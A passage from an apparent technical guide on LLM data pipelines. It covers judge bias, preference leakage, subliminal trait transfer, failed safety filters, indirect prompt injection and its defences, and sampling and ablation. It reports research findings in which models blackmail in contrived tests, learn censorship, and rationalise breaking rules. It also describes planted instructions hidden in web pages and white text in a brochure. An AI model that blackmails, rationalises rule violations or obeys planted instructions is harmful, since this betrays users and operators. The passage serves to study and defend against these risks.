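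Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model, and had the judge vote again. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 37.6%, only 4.9 points more than it gave the replacements. Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers 43.5%, which was 22.9 points more than it gave the replacements. With this control, about half of the results from earlier experiments were no longer statistically significant, although some real preference remained.

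Model names can also bias a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models grade sets of story constraints, which were picked from a shared list and so carried no writing style. Without labels, the models showed no preference for their own selections. They gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. A team should therefore remove model names from whatever the judge reads.

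Judges' preference for their own answers varies widely between models. *UDA* (2025) found that on one benchmark, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above those of other judges. The preference also depends on how it is measured. In the medical tests of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), Claude Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones but barely inflated their scores, and outside judges also ranked Opus first. The Qwen judges rarely ranked their own answers first, but placed them higher than the outside judges did.

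A judge may also favour answers from models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families compare answers by other models from those families. To avoid confusing bias with quality, they held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, so only the 7.6-point difference suggests favouritism. Across the families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it remained when the team controlled for human preferences. One likely reason is that each word of a same-family answer was about twice as predictable to the judge.

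### Preference leakage

A judge doesn't have to see its own text, or a relative's, for this to matter. An assistant trained on the judge's writing may pick up its style and earn a higher score for it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, identify three ways in which the model that writes the training data can be related to the judge:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, either through fine-tuning or by training on its output.
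- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a target model, called a student, on each set of answers. Each of two judges then compared its own student with the other judge's student.

Let W(a, b) be the win rate that judge b gives to the student of model a. The student's average win rate across the two judges is A = [W(a, a) + W(a, b)]/2, and the win rate from its own judge, model a, exceeds that average by the fraction [W(a, a) − A]/A. The preference leakage score is the mean of this fraction for the two students.

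If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other student 40%, each student averages 50%. The rating from a student's own judge is 10 points above that average, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. If both judges gave the first student 70%, the score would be 0, because both would rate that student higher by the same amount.

In one comparison, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, while GPT-4o gave it 44.9%. GPT-4o's rate for its own student was 19.9% above the two judges' average for that student, and Gemini's was 16.9% above. The score is the mean of these two figures, 18.4%. Either student could be reported as the better one, depending on the judge.

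The table shows the average score on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Leakage was large in both pairs that included Gemini and almost absent in the third. The score can't show which judge is responsible. If GPT-4o had rated the students equally and Gemini had given its own student 70%, the score would still be about 21%. When people compared a sample of 100 answers, Gemini showed the strongest bias towards its own student. GPT-4o and Llama may also write too similarly for either to favour its own student much.

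How closely the two models were related made a clear difference in tests with Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between the data's author and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student trained on the judge's answers wrote the data for a new student. The judge's preference was almost as strong after this extra step. The preference could therefore affect a team that generates data with a small open model, if that model learned from the judge.

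Leakage was highest in the smallest student of each family tested. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn recurring surface features of the data, such as formatting. Leakage also rose with the share of training data written by the judge, which they varied from 10% upwards, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. Mixing in some human-written tickets would help the manufacturer, but wouldn't guarantee a fair score.

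Style seems to be one of the main causes. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style before judging, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges favored their own students' answers even though they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming questions.

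### What the remedies leave unsolved

The simplest remedy is to use an unrelated judge. If the manufacturer compares assistants trained on data from two models, the judge should be unrelated to both, and preferably not the model that filtered the data either. Leakage was much lower when the related model only chose between pairs of answers for training and wrote none of them, but it was still 5.2%.

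But developers rarely disclose their models' training data, so a judge from another company may have been trained on the same outputs. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement alone can't show whether two models are independent. An unrelated judge also has its own biases. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing which model families were on a panel of judges altered 18.5% of the results relative to a balanced panel. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 55.4% of the verdicts, so the team should run every comparison in both orders.

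Human labels avoid the problem of relatedness, but people disagree too. The two annotators in the same experiment agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Technicians with the manual open would probably agree more often about a repair. The bigger difficulty is the number of labels needed to detect a small improvement. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

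A small set of human labels may correct a judge's bias better than changing its prompt. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose an answer from a related student model than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 after they told GPT-4 to be impartial. Having it reason first reduced the difference to 15.6. Estimating the bias from similar labelled examples and subtracting it reduced the difference to 7.3, so a good part of the bias remained.

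Questions written after the training data was finished can't have been copied into it, but the data can still contain semantic duplicates of them. A new ticket about a dirty intake filter, for example, resembles hundreds of old ones. New questions also don't correct for a biased judge. If the model that processed the training data also writes the questions, they may share the data's gaps and patterns, just as generated retrieval questions can favour one search system. New tickets from technicians are safer, and tickets about a machine that wasn't in the training data are an even stronger test.

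Mechanical checks keep the judge's taste out of the score. A script can compare a torque value and its unit with the manual, and the answer's writing style won't affect the result. But the script can't easily determine whether an answer about valve V3 explains the safety condition clearly, and it doesn't protect against contamination. Programs check the answers in both MBPP and CodeForces, the benchmarks for which Spiesberger and colleagues found so many duplicates. The manufacturer could therefore run its script on tickets that arrived after it finished the training data, and use a judge only for the parts of each answer that the script can't check.

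## Unwanted behaviour and planted instructions in processed data

The checks described so far are for faults that a careful reader could find, such as a wrong torque value or a reworded test question. A target model can also pick up habits from the processing model that are not visible in any record. The documents are another risk, because outsiders write some of them and may include text meant to control any model that reads it.

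### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their experiment, described in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write number sequences. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student model, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers fine-tuned to misbehave broadly also passed on that behaviour, even after a filter removed numbers with bad associations.

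The usual explanation depends on shared initialisation, which means that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, its output then changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives the output's sensitivity to each weight. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of the two changes is

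Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the input is about.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its output is a + 2b on one input and a − 2b on another. The teacher's trait comes from a higher a, which raises both outputs. To match the first output, the student raises a slightly and b by twice as much. To match the second, it raises a again and lowers b. The changes to b cancel, leaving the student with a higher a. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its step may not point the same way.

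*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this argument covers only the first step near the shared starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested later steps in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student trained only on the teacher's three meaningless outputs for images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

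The gradient for matching the meaningless outputs was almost perpendicular to the gradient for recognising digits (average cosine 0.008), but the slight agreement added up over about 300 steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still matched the meaningless outputs just as well. A team can do this only if it can already measure the unwanted trait. A milder remedy, which at first keeps the student's outputs close to the untrained model's, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

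### Paraphrases, skills and other base models

Many more teams have a model reword text than train on lists of numbers. Gisler and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. A judge rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words linked to the animal. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on paraphrases by a model without the instruction. When the animal was the dolphin, the first copy chose it 19.1 points more often than the second. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins still increased the choice of dolphins by 18.1 points.

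*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), by contrast, cites earlier experiments in which shuffling or paraphrasing destroyed the signal. The findings are compatible if the signal lies in the biased model's choice of words, because that model would add the signal when it writes a paraphrase, and later changes to the text could remove it. Having an unrelated model reword the data as the final step might therefore help, but a team would have to test this.

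Skills can also transfer through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 Alpaca instructions unrelated to counting. Fine-tuning the original model, the "student", on these answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. In other experiments, students partly acquired a hidden rule for switching to French and a tendency to cheat at chess. The letter-counting student learned from text alone, but the chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which a plain file of training text doesn't contain.

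In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler account, in which the student learns a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like such a vector, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar one. Undoing this change removed over half of the trait. A preference for an animal didn't transfer if that animal's vector had no effect when added directly. The account seems incomplete for skills, since the best steering vector that Dubiński and colleagues found raised letter-counting accuracy only to 48.8%.

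Testing the student for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait instead, such as a preference for another colour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from changes in the student's weights, without using the training data. This method could eventually help teams audit a model.

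It is less settled whether the teacher and student need the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and Blank and colleagues argue that different models represent the same concept by different directions. But Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer between different models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They fine-tuned many small students on number sequences and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student.

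| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

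A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The medians leave out the students that didn't beat the controls, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage their language skills. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, and the preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

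Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning required training a small set of added weights with an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately. But Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, so a team shouldn't count on its training settings to prevent it.

The manufacturer is most exposed if it generates data with a fine-tuned version of its target model, or with the target model under a prompt that gives it a strong attitude. An instruction to write like an enthusiastic compressor salesman could affect more than the sales text. Self-distillation with an unmodified copy of the target model and a neutral prompt carries little of this risk, because the copy has no added trait to pass on. Using a processing model from another family reduces the risk from number-like signals, but ordinary answers can still transfer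 habits between families.

### Why deleting bad examples can fail

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. It doesn't extend this claim to other model families. When SFT causes a bad trait, deleting the examples that display it often fails to remove the trait. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (Engels and Nanda, June 2026) examines why.

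The study covered three of Gemini's traits. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It expressed doubt that the year was 2026 when summarising documents from that year. In a highly contrived test, it used compromising information for blackmail.

To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers, Engels and Nanda took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to them. The date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not with Olmo 3's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Training on answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also produced scores roughly in line with those models' own. Distress fell when the prompts changed, but it depended little on which model wrote the answers.

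Engels and Nanda then looked for the prompts behind each behaviour. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers on just one of these sets was enough to produce the corresponding behaviour. Using Olmo's answers on that set and Gemini's on all other prompts removed it. Dropping the set had almost no effect.

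They had listed seven possible reasons why filters fail, and the results fit some better than others.

| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples escape the filter, and the model generalises from them | Fits the results, but no experiment isolates it |
| Subliminal learning | Counts against it: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initial weights |
| The model learns that it is Gemini and behaves as pretraining texts describe Gemini | Counts against a simple version: the three traits responded differently |
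| The model infers a whole character from the examples, and filtering leaves enough clues to it | Mild support: date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | May explain distress, but not the other two traits |
| Certain prompts cause the trait even with good answers | May explain distress in part, but changing only the answers removed the other two traits |
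| Pretraining fixes the trait whatever the fine-tuning data | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail in this setting |

In October, Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models with different initial weights, which seems to weaken the case against subliminal learning. Subliminal learning is still unlikely to be the main cause, because that transfer was usually small when student models learned from sampled text.

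Dropping prompts has a different effect from replacing their answers. If a team drops every role-play prompt, the target model can still generalise to role-play from the teacher's other answers. Replacement answers demonstrate different behaviour for the role-play prompts themselves.

Arthur Conmy reproduced the pattern with open models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. He trained an NVIDIA Nemotron model on answers to 20,000 prompts from Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of one version of the test. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2%, while replacing their answers with ones from Qwen3.5-9B reduced it to 8.7%. When Conmy used a pretrained Qwen model as the student instead, the rate stayed at 0% to 1%, so the transfer depended on the student.

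Conmy also tested censorship. Qwen3.5-9B often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. A small Llama model denied about 1% of such facts before training on Qwen's ordinary answers and about 35% afterwards. This happened even though a filter had removed everything related to sensitive Chinese topics, which was only 4 of 20,000 examples. Adding 660 prompts about China, only 3% of the training set, cut the rate to about 5% when the answers came from a more honest model but raised it to 48% when they came from Qwen.

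In another experiment, Conmy tested whether a student behaves like Gemma because it believes it is Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names changed what the student said about its identity but not how much distress it expressed.

A filter can remove wrong torque values but may not remove the processing model's habits. If that model tends to blame the technician when a machine fails, the manufacturer could delete the worst answers and still get an assistant that blames technicians. It would do better to keep those questions and have support staff or another model write new answers.

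The replacements should be limited to the prompts that matter. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that training on another family's outputs can damage a model's abilities. Qwen models lost some ability even when trained on answers from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The improbability of the answers under the student model predicted the damage only weakly, so choosing more probable replacements may not prevent it.

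### Excuses learned from worked reasoning

Fine-tuning examples often include the processing model's reasoning, which can teach the fine-tuned model to make excuses. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 30 November 2026) reports a small test of this. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to favour gambles, and it sometimes rationalised breaking a rule to take one. The original model served as the control. Each model wrote three data sets. The first contained dilemmas where either choice was allowed, the second contained dilemmas with a rule requiring the guaranteed option, and the third was 90% everyday tasks and 10% rule-bound dilemmas.

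Student models trained on the altered model's reasoning and answers also learned to rationalise. This could happen even when the training data included only dilemmas where either choice was allowed, and so contained no violation for a filter to find. Koghuashvili also confirmed the transfer in Gemma 4 12B and a Llama-based DeepSeek model, so it is unlikely to be explained by the student and the altered model sharing a starting point.

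The evidence is still limited to one deliberately altered teacher and choices between a gamble and a certain outcome, with a single Qwen student for each combination of teacher and data set. It doesn't show how often ordinary processing models pass on this habit. The students also trained on the biased reasoning itself, so they didn't pick up the habit from unrelated text. But a reviewer who reads only the final answers could miss it. An assistant with the habit might acknowledge the 250-hour limit for a dusty site and then argue that the limit doesn't apply to this particular quarry.

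### Instructions planted in documents

In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, document or other source that a language model will read. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) explains that this works because models process instructions and data in the same context. It is also hard to detect, since a planted sentence may look harmless until a model reads it as part of a particular task.

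People already plant instructions in public web pages. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found instructions aimed at crawlers, search pipelines, customer-support agents and hiring systems. Some were meant to manipulate reputations, others to protect a site's content. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. PDFs can also hide text, and *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that extraction discards the layout that would have revealed the text as suspicious.

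Suppose a filter supplier's brochure contains white text on a white background, telling language models to present its filter as the approved part for every compressor. The effect depends on the operator that reads it:

- A generating model might write question-answer pairs that recommend the filter, and the assistant would train on them.
- A judge might give those pairs top marks.
- An annotating model might add every machine's name to the keywords, so that the chunk turns up for unrelated questions.

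Even if every processing model ignores the instruction, the text can remain in the index, and the answering model reads it when a technician's question retrieves the chunk. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that such attacks can succeed in realistic retrieval systems. The grounding check gives little protection against them, because the planted claim is in the source. A few poisoned records can also do damage in a training set. In Engels and Nanda's experiment, which involved no attack, using Gemini's answers for 89 of the 10,000 prompts raised the blackmail rate.

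### Defences and how far they work

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes defence against injection as an active research area. Measures that limit the damage by design have predictable effects, but a team has to test those that depend on how a model behaves.

**Quoting the document as data.** The prompt can place the document between markers and state that everything inside is material to process, not instructions to follow. The markers should include a random string that changes with each call, so that a document can't include a matching closing marker. This is easy to do, but the model still reads the prompt's instructions and the document in one context, and may follow instructions in the document. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains a model to read marked data blocks without executing them. It uses two public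 benchmarks to measure the share of attacks in which the model follows the planted instruction. The protection depends on this training, so adding similar markers to another model's prompt won't reproduce it.

**Fixed output schemas.** If an operator may return only a whole number from 1 to 5, a script can reject everything else. A hostile document can then influence at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of each result, but it can still turn a 1 into a 5, which may be all the attacker wants. A schema protects free-text fields much less, because valid JSON can still recommend the wrong filter. The manufacturer can narrow such fields, for example by accepting only part numbers from its catalogue.

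Removing tools has the most predictable effect, because without them a processing model can't send email, run code or open web pages, whatever it reads. The model also shouldn't receive passwords or other customers' records, since it might copy them into its output. Processing one document per call keeps a hostile document from affecting the records of others in the same batch, but none of these measures stops the model from writing a poisoned record.

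**Source allow-lists.** The manufacturer can accept its own manuals automatically and hold supplier brochures, web pages and tickets for stricter checks. This blocks documents from unknown sources, but not a planted instruction in an approved one. Khodayari and Acharya note that both a site's owners and its contributors can embed instructions, so approving a web address doesn't make every comment on it safe. For files that shouldn't change, the pipeline can store a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents, and stop if a later copy's hash differs.

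A second model can process the same document, and a script can flag any differences between the two outputs. This catches an attack that works on only one of the models. If each model follows 10% of planted instructions and their failures are as strongly correlated as the judges' errors in the earlier example, both would follow about 6%. The comparison would miss at most that share, because it could still catch cases where both models follow the instruction but produce different text.

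Giving the second model a different view of the document makes the check stronger. One model can read the PDF's text layer and the other an image of the page. White text on a white background appears in the text layer but not in the image, so a script can flag words that occur only in the text layer. This won't catch an instruction printed in ordinary type. The grant-evaluation system normalises the text before evaluation and has the evaluator score signs of an injection attempt. The score can alert reviewers, but it still relies on a model's judgement.

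The manufacturer can measure its exposure to planted instructions by putting a harmless one, such as "add the word 'marigold' to the title", in copies of 100 documents. If no title contains the word, the true rate for that kind of instruction is probably below 3%, though a more skilful attacker might succeed more often. The team should vary the instruction's wording and position, run the test on each operator, and keep the test copies out of the real data.

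If a planted instruction gets through, the team can use the source identifier stored with each record to find everything derived from the document that contained it. The team should remove the affected chunk and its title, summary and keywords, then regenerate them from a clean copy of the document. It should do the same with any question-answer pairs. If the assistant has already been trained on those pairs, the team has to retrain it from a version that wasn't trained on them.

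## Running and checking a pipeline

The source identifier helps the team with ordinary faults as well as with tracing poisoned documents, so the manufacturer should start storing it before the first run. People should then read samples of the data, and the team should test whether each step that uses a model improves the assistant or the search.

### Records for every item

For the rejected answer about valve V3, which added advice to wear eye protection, the pipeline could store these fields:

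| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source span | K-220 manual, Rev. C, page 62, section 9.2, with the exact text | find every affected pair when the manual changes |
| Model and version | a dated version name, or a hash of the weights file | separate the output of different models |
| Prompt | the full text sent, with a version number | rerun the step |
| Settings | temperature 0.7, limit of 400 tokens | rerun the step |
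| Score | 0.42 for grounding, with the judge's version | change the threshold without new calls |
| Reason for rejection | "adds eye protection" | tell a bad record from a bad filter |

In CuratorKIT, each record has a history that steps can add to but can't change. Each entry lists the step's name and version, the time, a hash of the configuration, and notes such as problems flagged by the judge. Rejected records go into a separate file with the name of the step and a reason such as "hallucination_contract_failed:0.42". Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat any record that disappears without a reason as a bug. Each run also produces a summary with the number of records at every stage, the tokens used, and a hash of each output file.

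Counting the reasons for rejection can reveal a broken filter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested CuratorKIT's safety filters on 184 records in four batches, which contained credentials, personal details, hostile answers and, as a control, clean text. The credentials filter rejected all 184. They present this as a success because no credentials got through, but the filter also rejected the whole clean batch, and the later filters received no records to test. The filter's limits on how random text could be were probably too strict, since the software's instructions recommend looser ones for prose.

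Reproducing a run takes more than the model's name, because providers often offer a model under a general name and later put a newer version behind it. The pipeline's output then changes even though its prompt, settings and configuration hash stay the same. CuratorKIT's examples use such general names, such as "gpt-4o-mini". If a judge model changes halfway through a run and starts scoring everything 0.05 lower, a pair that would have scored 0.72 gets 0.67 and fails a threshold of 0.7. The team might then blame its latest prompt edit instead of the provider's change.

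The manufacturer should request a dated version where one exists and save every raw reply, because the provider may retire that version. It can also rerun 100 fixed records at the start of each run. Replies vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the manufacturer should first run these records twice in a row to measure the normal variation. An open-weight model on its own machines changes only when somebody replaces the file.

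### Reading a random sample

Before anyone reads the data, the team should define a serious error, for example an answer that could injure a technician or damage a machine. Someone then compares randomly chosen pairs with the original pages of the manual. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

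p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a sample of 300 pairs contains no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 0.99%, or about 715 of the 72,000 pairs. One serious error in the sample raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. Getting the limit below 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 pairs with no serious errors, so the company should have someone read every answer about releasing pressure instead of relying on a sample.

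The calculation assumes that the reader notices every serious error. If the reader misses one in five, the limit for 300 clean pairs rises to about 1.25%. The team can measure how many errors the reader misses by planting known errors in the sample. CuratorKIT includes a tool for testing filters that replaces some answers with faulty ones, and it would work for testing people too. After fixing a fault, the team needs a fresh sample, because the old one no longer represents the data.

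Rare groups need their own samples. Suppose 360 of the 72,000 pairs, or 0.5%, are about an old compressor whose manual exists only as a poor scan. A random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them, and all 360 could be wrong without the overall error rate reaching 1%. Finding no serious errors in 60 pairs from this group would put its rate of serious errors below about 5%. Torque tables, translated tickets and answers that depend on an exception are also worth sampling separately. The rejected pairs need a sample too, since a filter can discard more good pairs than bad ones.

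### Testing each step

A clean sample shows that the data is accurate, but not that every step was worth running. To test a step, the team needs an ablation, which compares results with and without it.

The training sets should be the same size, or the comparison will also measure the effect of having more data. Liang and colleagues tested DataFlow's filter this way, training Qwen2.5-7B on either 5,000 filtered examples or 5,000 random ones from the same pool. Filtering raised the average maths score from 37.3 to 39.8 on Alpaca and from 39.9 to 44.8 on WizardLM's data. On data that DataFlow had generated, it raised the score only from 49.3 to 49.7. A filter that works well on a public data set may therefore add little to a team's own pairs.

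Examples can also differ in length, so Deng and colleagues trained on 1.5 million tokens of either original data or data prepared by their system, DataEvolver. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 39.3% with the original data and 52.1% with the prepared data, so the gain didn't come from extra tokens.

The comparison should also include the model without any fine-tuning. In Deng and colleagues' main experiment, fine-tuning on 5,000 original examples made the model worse in 8 of 21 cases. In those cases, part of any improvement over the original data comes from avoiding that damage.

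Teams should also compare each step with the cheapest alternative that might do the same job. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, filtering raised ROUGE-L by 0.016 when a 1.7-billion-parameter model had written the pairs and by 0.003 when an 8-billion-parameter model had. Switching from the smaller model to the larger one without filtering raised it by 0.051, so a team using the smaller model would have gained more from replacing it than from adding filters.

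Chance alone can produce a convincing gain. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, fine-tuned a model that handles images and text on ten random sets of 10,000 examples. The scores averaged 31.9 but ranged from 31.5 to 32.5. A team that tried ten variations with no real effect and reported only the best could have claimed a gain of 0.6 points over the average.

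### A plan for the manuals

The manufacturer needs test questions that no processing model has written, reworded or filtered. It could collect 600 new tickets after finishing the training data and have technicians write the answers from the manuals. About a quarter of the tickets should concern machines whose manuals it kept out of training. It should search the training pairs for semantic duplicates of the test tickets, as described earlier. The team would use 400 tickets to compare versions of the pipeline, and someone outside the team would keep the other 200 for a final check.

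| Step tested | With the step | Cheap control |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning as a whole | 10,000 pairs from the full pipeline | the untrained target model with the same retrieved passages |
| Generation | the same 10,000 pairs | a script builds pairs from the troubleshooting tables to replace the generated ones |
| Rewriting | the same 10,000 pairs | ticket answers as the staff wrote them |
| Judge | the same 10,000 pairs | 10,000 random pairs that pass the script for numbers and units |
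| Enrichment | the enriched index | the same chunks with only the manual's title, revision and headings |

This requires four training sets. Training three copies of the model on each takes about six hours in total on the GPU from the earlier estimate, assuming 8 billion parameters and 500 tokens per pair. Before comparing results, the team should confirm that each step's output reaches the model or the index, because the retrieval study described earlier had to withdraw an evaluation in which an output did not.

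The team then compares the middle-scoring copy from each set. Suppose exactly one of the two assistants is right on 60 of the 400 tickets. If neither assistant is better, each should be right on about 30 of those. The difference in accuracy has a 95% margin of 1.96 × √60/400, or 3.8 percentage points. To exceed that margin, the assistant with the extra step would have to be right on at least 38 of the 60.

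The team can keep a step only if its gain over the simple control exceeds this margin and serious errors don't increase. This rule will remove some steps with small benefits, since the team would need about 1,600 tickets to detect a gain of two points. It can also keep useless steps by chance. With five independent comparisons of useless steps, the chance that at least one passes is about 12%, which is one reason to save the last 200 tickets for the end.

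The team should remove one step at a time and test again after each removal. If the judge and the script catch the same wrong answers, removing either one will seem harmless, but removing both may let those answers through.

A safety check needs a different test. If it catches one dangerous answer per 1,000 checked, its benefit won't show up in an average over 400 tickets. The team should plant dangerous answers in the data and count how many the check catches.

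### Agents that design the pipeline

A language model can also choose the steps. *LLM-AutoDP* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches over four groups of operators: cleaning, rewriting, generation and selection. A pipeline can use one to four groups in any order, which gives 64 possibilities, plus the option of leaving the data alone. The agent proposes a few pipelines. The system runs each one, fine-tunes a small model on the output and reports how much better the model did than with the raw data. The agent uses these scores to propose the next few, and usually stops after four or five rounds.

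On three of five medical data sets, models trained on data from the agent's chosen pipeline won 82% to 89% of comparisons against models trained on raw data, with GPT-4 as the judge. On the fourth they won 61% to 66%, and on the fifth the agent left the data unchanged. To save time, the system tests pipelines on 20% of the data, skips records that a classifier labels clean and reuses results when two pipelines start with the same steps. This cut the search time from 37–50 hours to 2.5–4.8 hours.

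The agent also beat random search, winning 50% to 73% of the comparisons. But random search tried only five pipelines, while the agent tested seven in its first two rounds in the one example that Huang and colleagues print. Most of the gain in that example came from adding rewriting. Cleaning alone improved on raw data by 0.03, cleaning followed by rewriting by 0.68, and the best three-step pipeline by 0.75. A person could have found most of that gain with one ablation. GPT-4 may also simply give higher ratings to the style of answer that a model learns from rewritten text.

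DataEvolver has a larger search space because it can write new operators. It starts from 20 good examples, infers what the finished data should look like and plans a pipeline. It runs the pipeline on a sample, and a judge compares the output with the 20 examples. The system turns the differences into instructions for the next version. Deng and colleagues report an average gain of about 10 points over training on the original data. Preparing 5,000 examples took about 1.6 hours, compared with 2.5 for DataFlow. The system can overfit to its 20 examples and to the judge's standard of quality. The choice of examples had a modest effect, with three sets giving maths scores between 66.1 and 67.7.

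DataFlow-Agent builds a pipeline from a written request. It looks for suitable operators in DataFlow's library, writes any that are missing and corrects errors that appear in a trial run. Liang and colleagues tested it on 18 requests, and a judge scored how well each pipeline matched a reference. The average score was 0.80 against a written specification and 0.49 against reference code. For the vaguest requests, the averages fell to 0.60 and 0.23. A pipeline that differs from the reference can still be good, but the researchers didn't train any models in this test, so it doesn't show whether the pipelines produce useful data.

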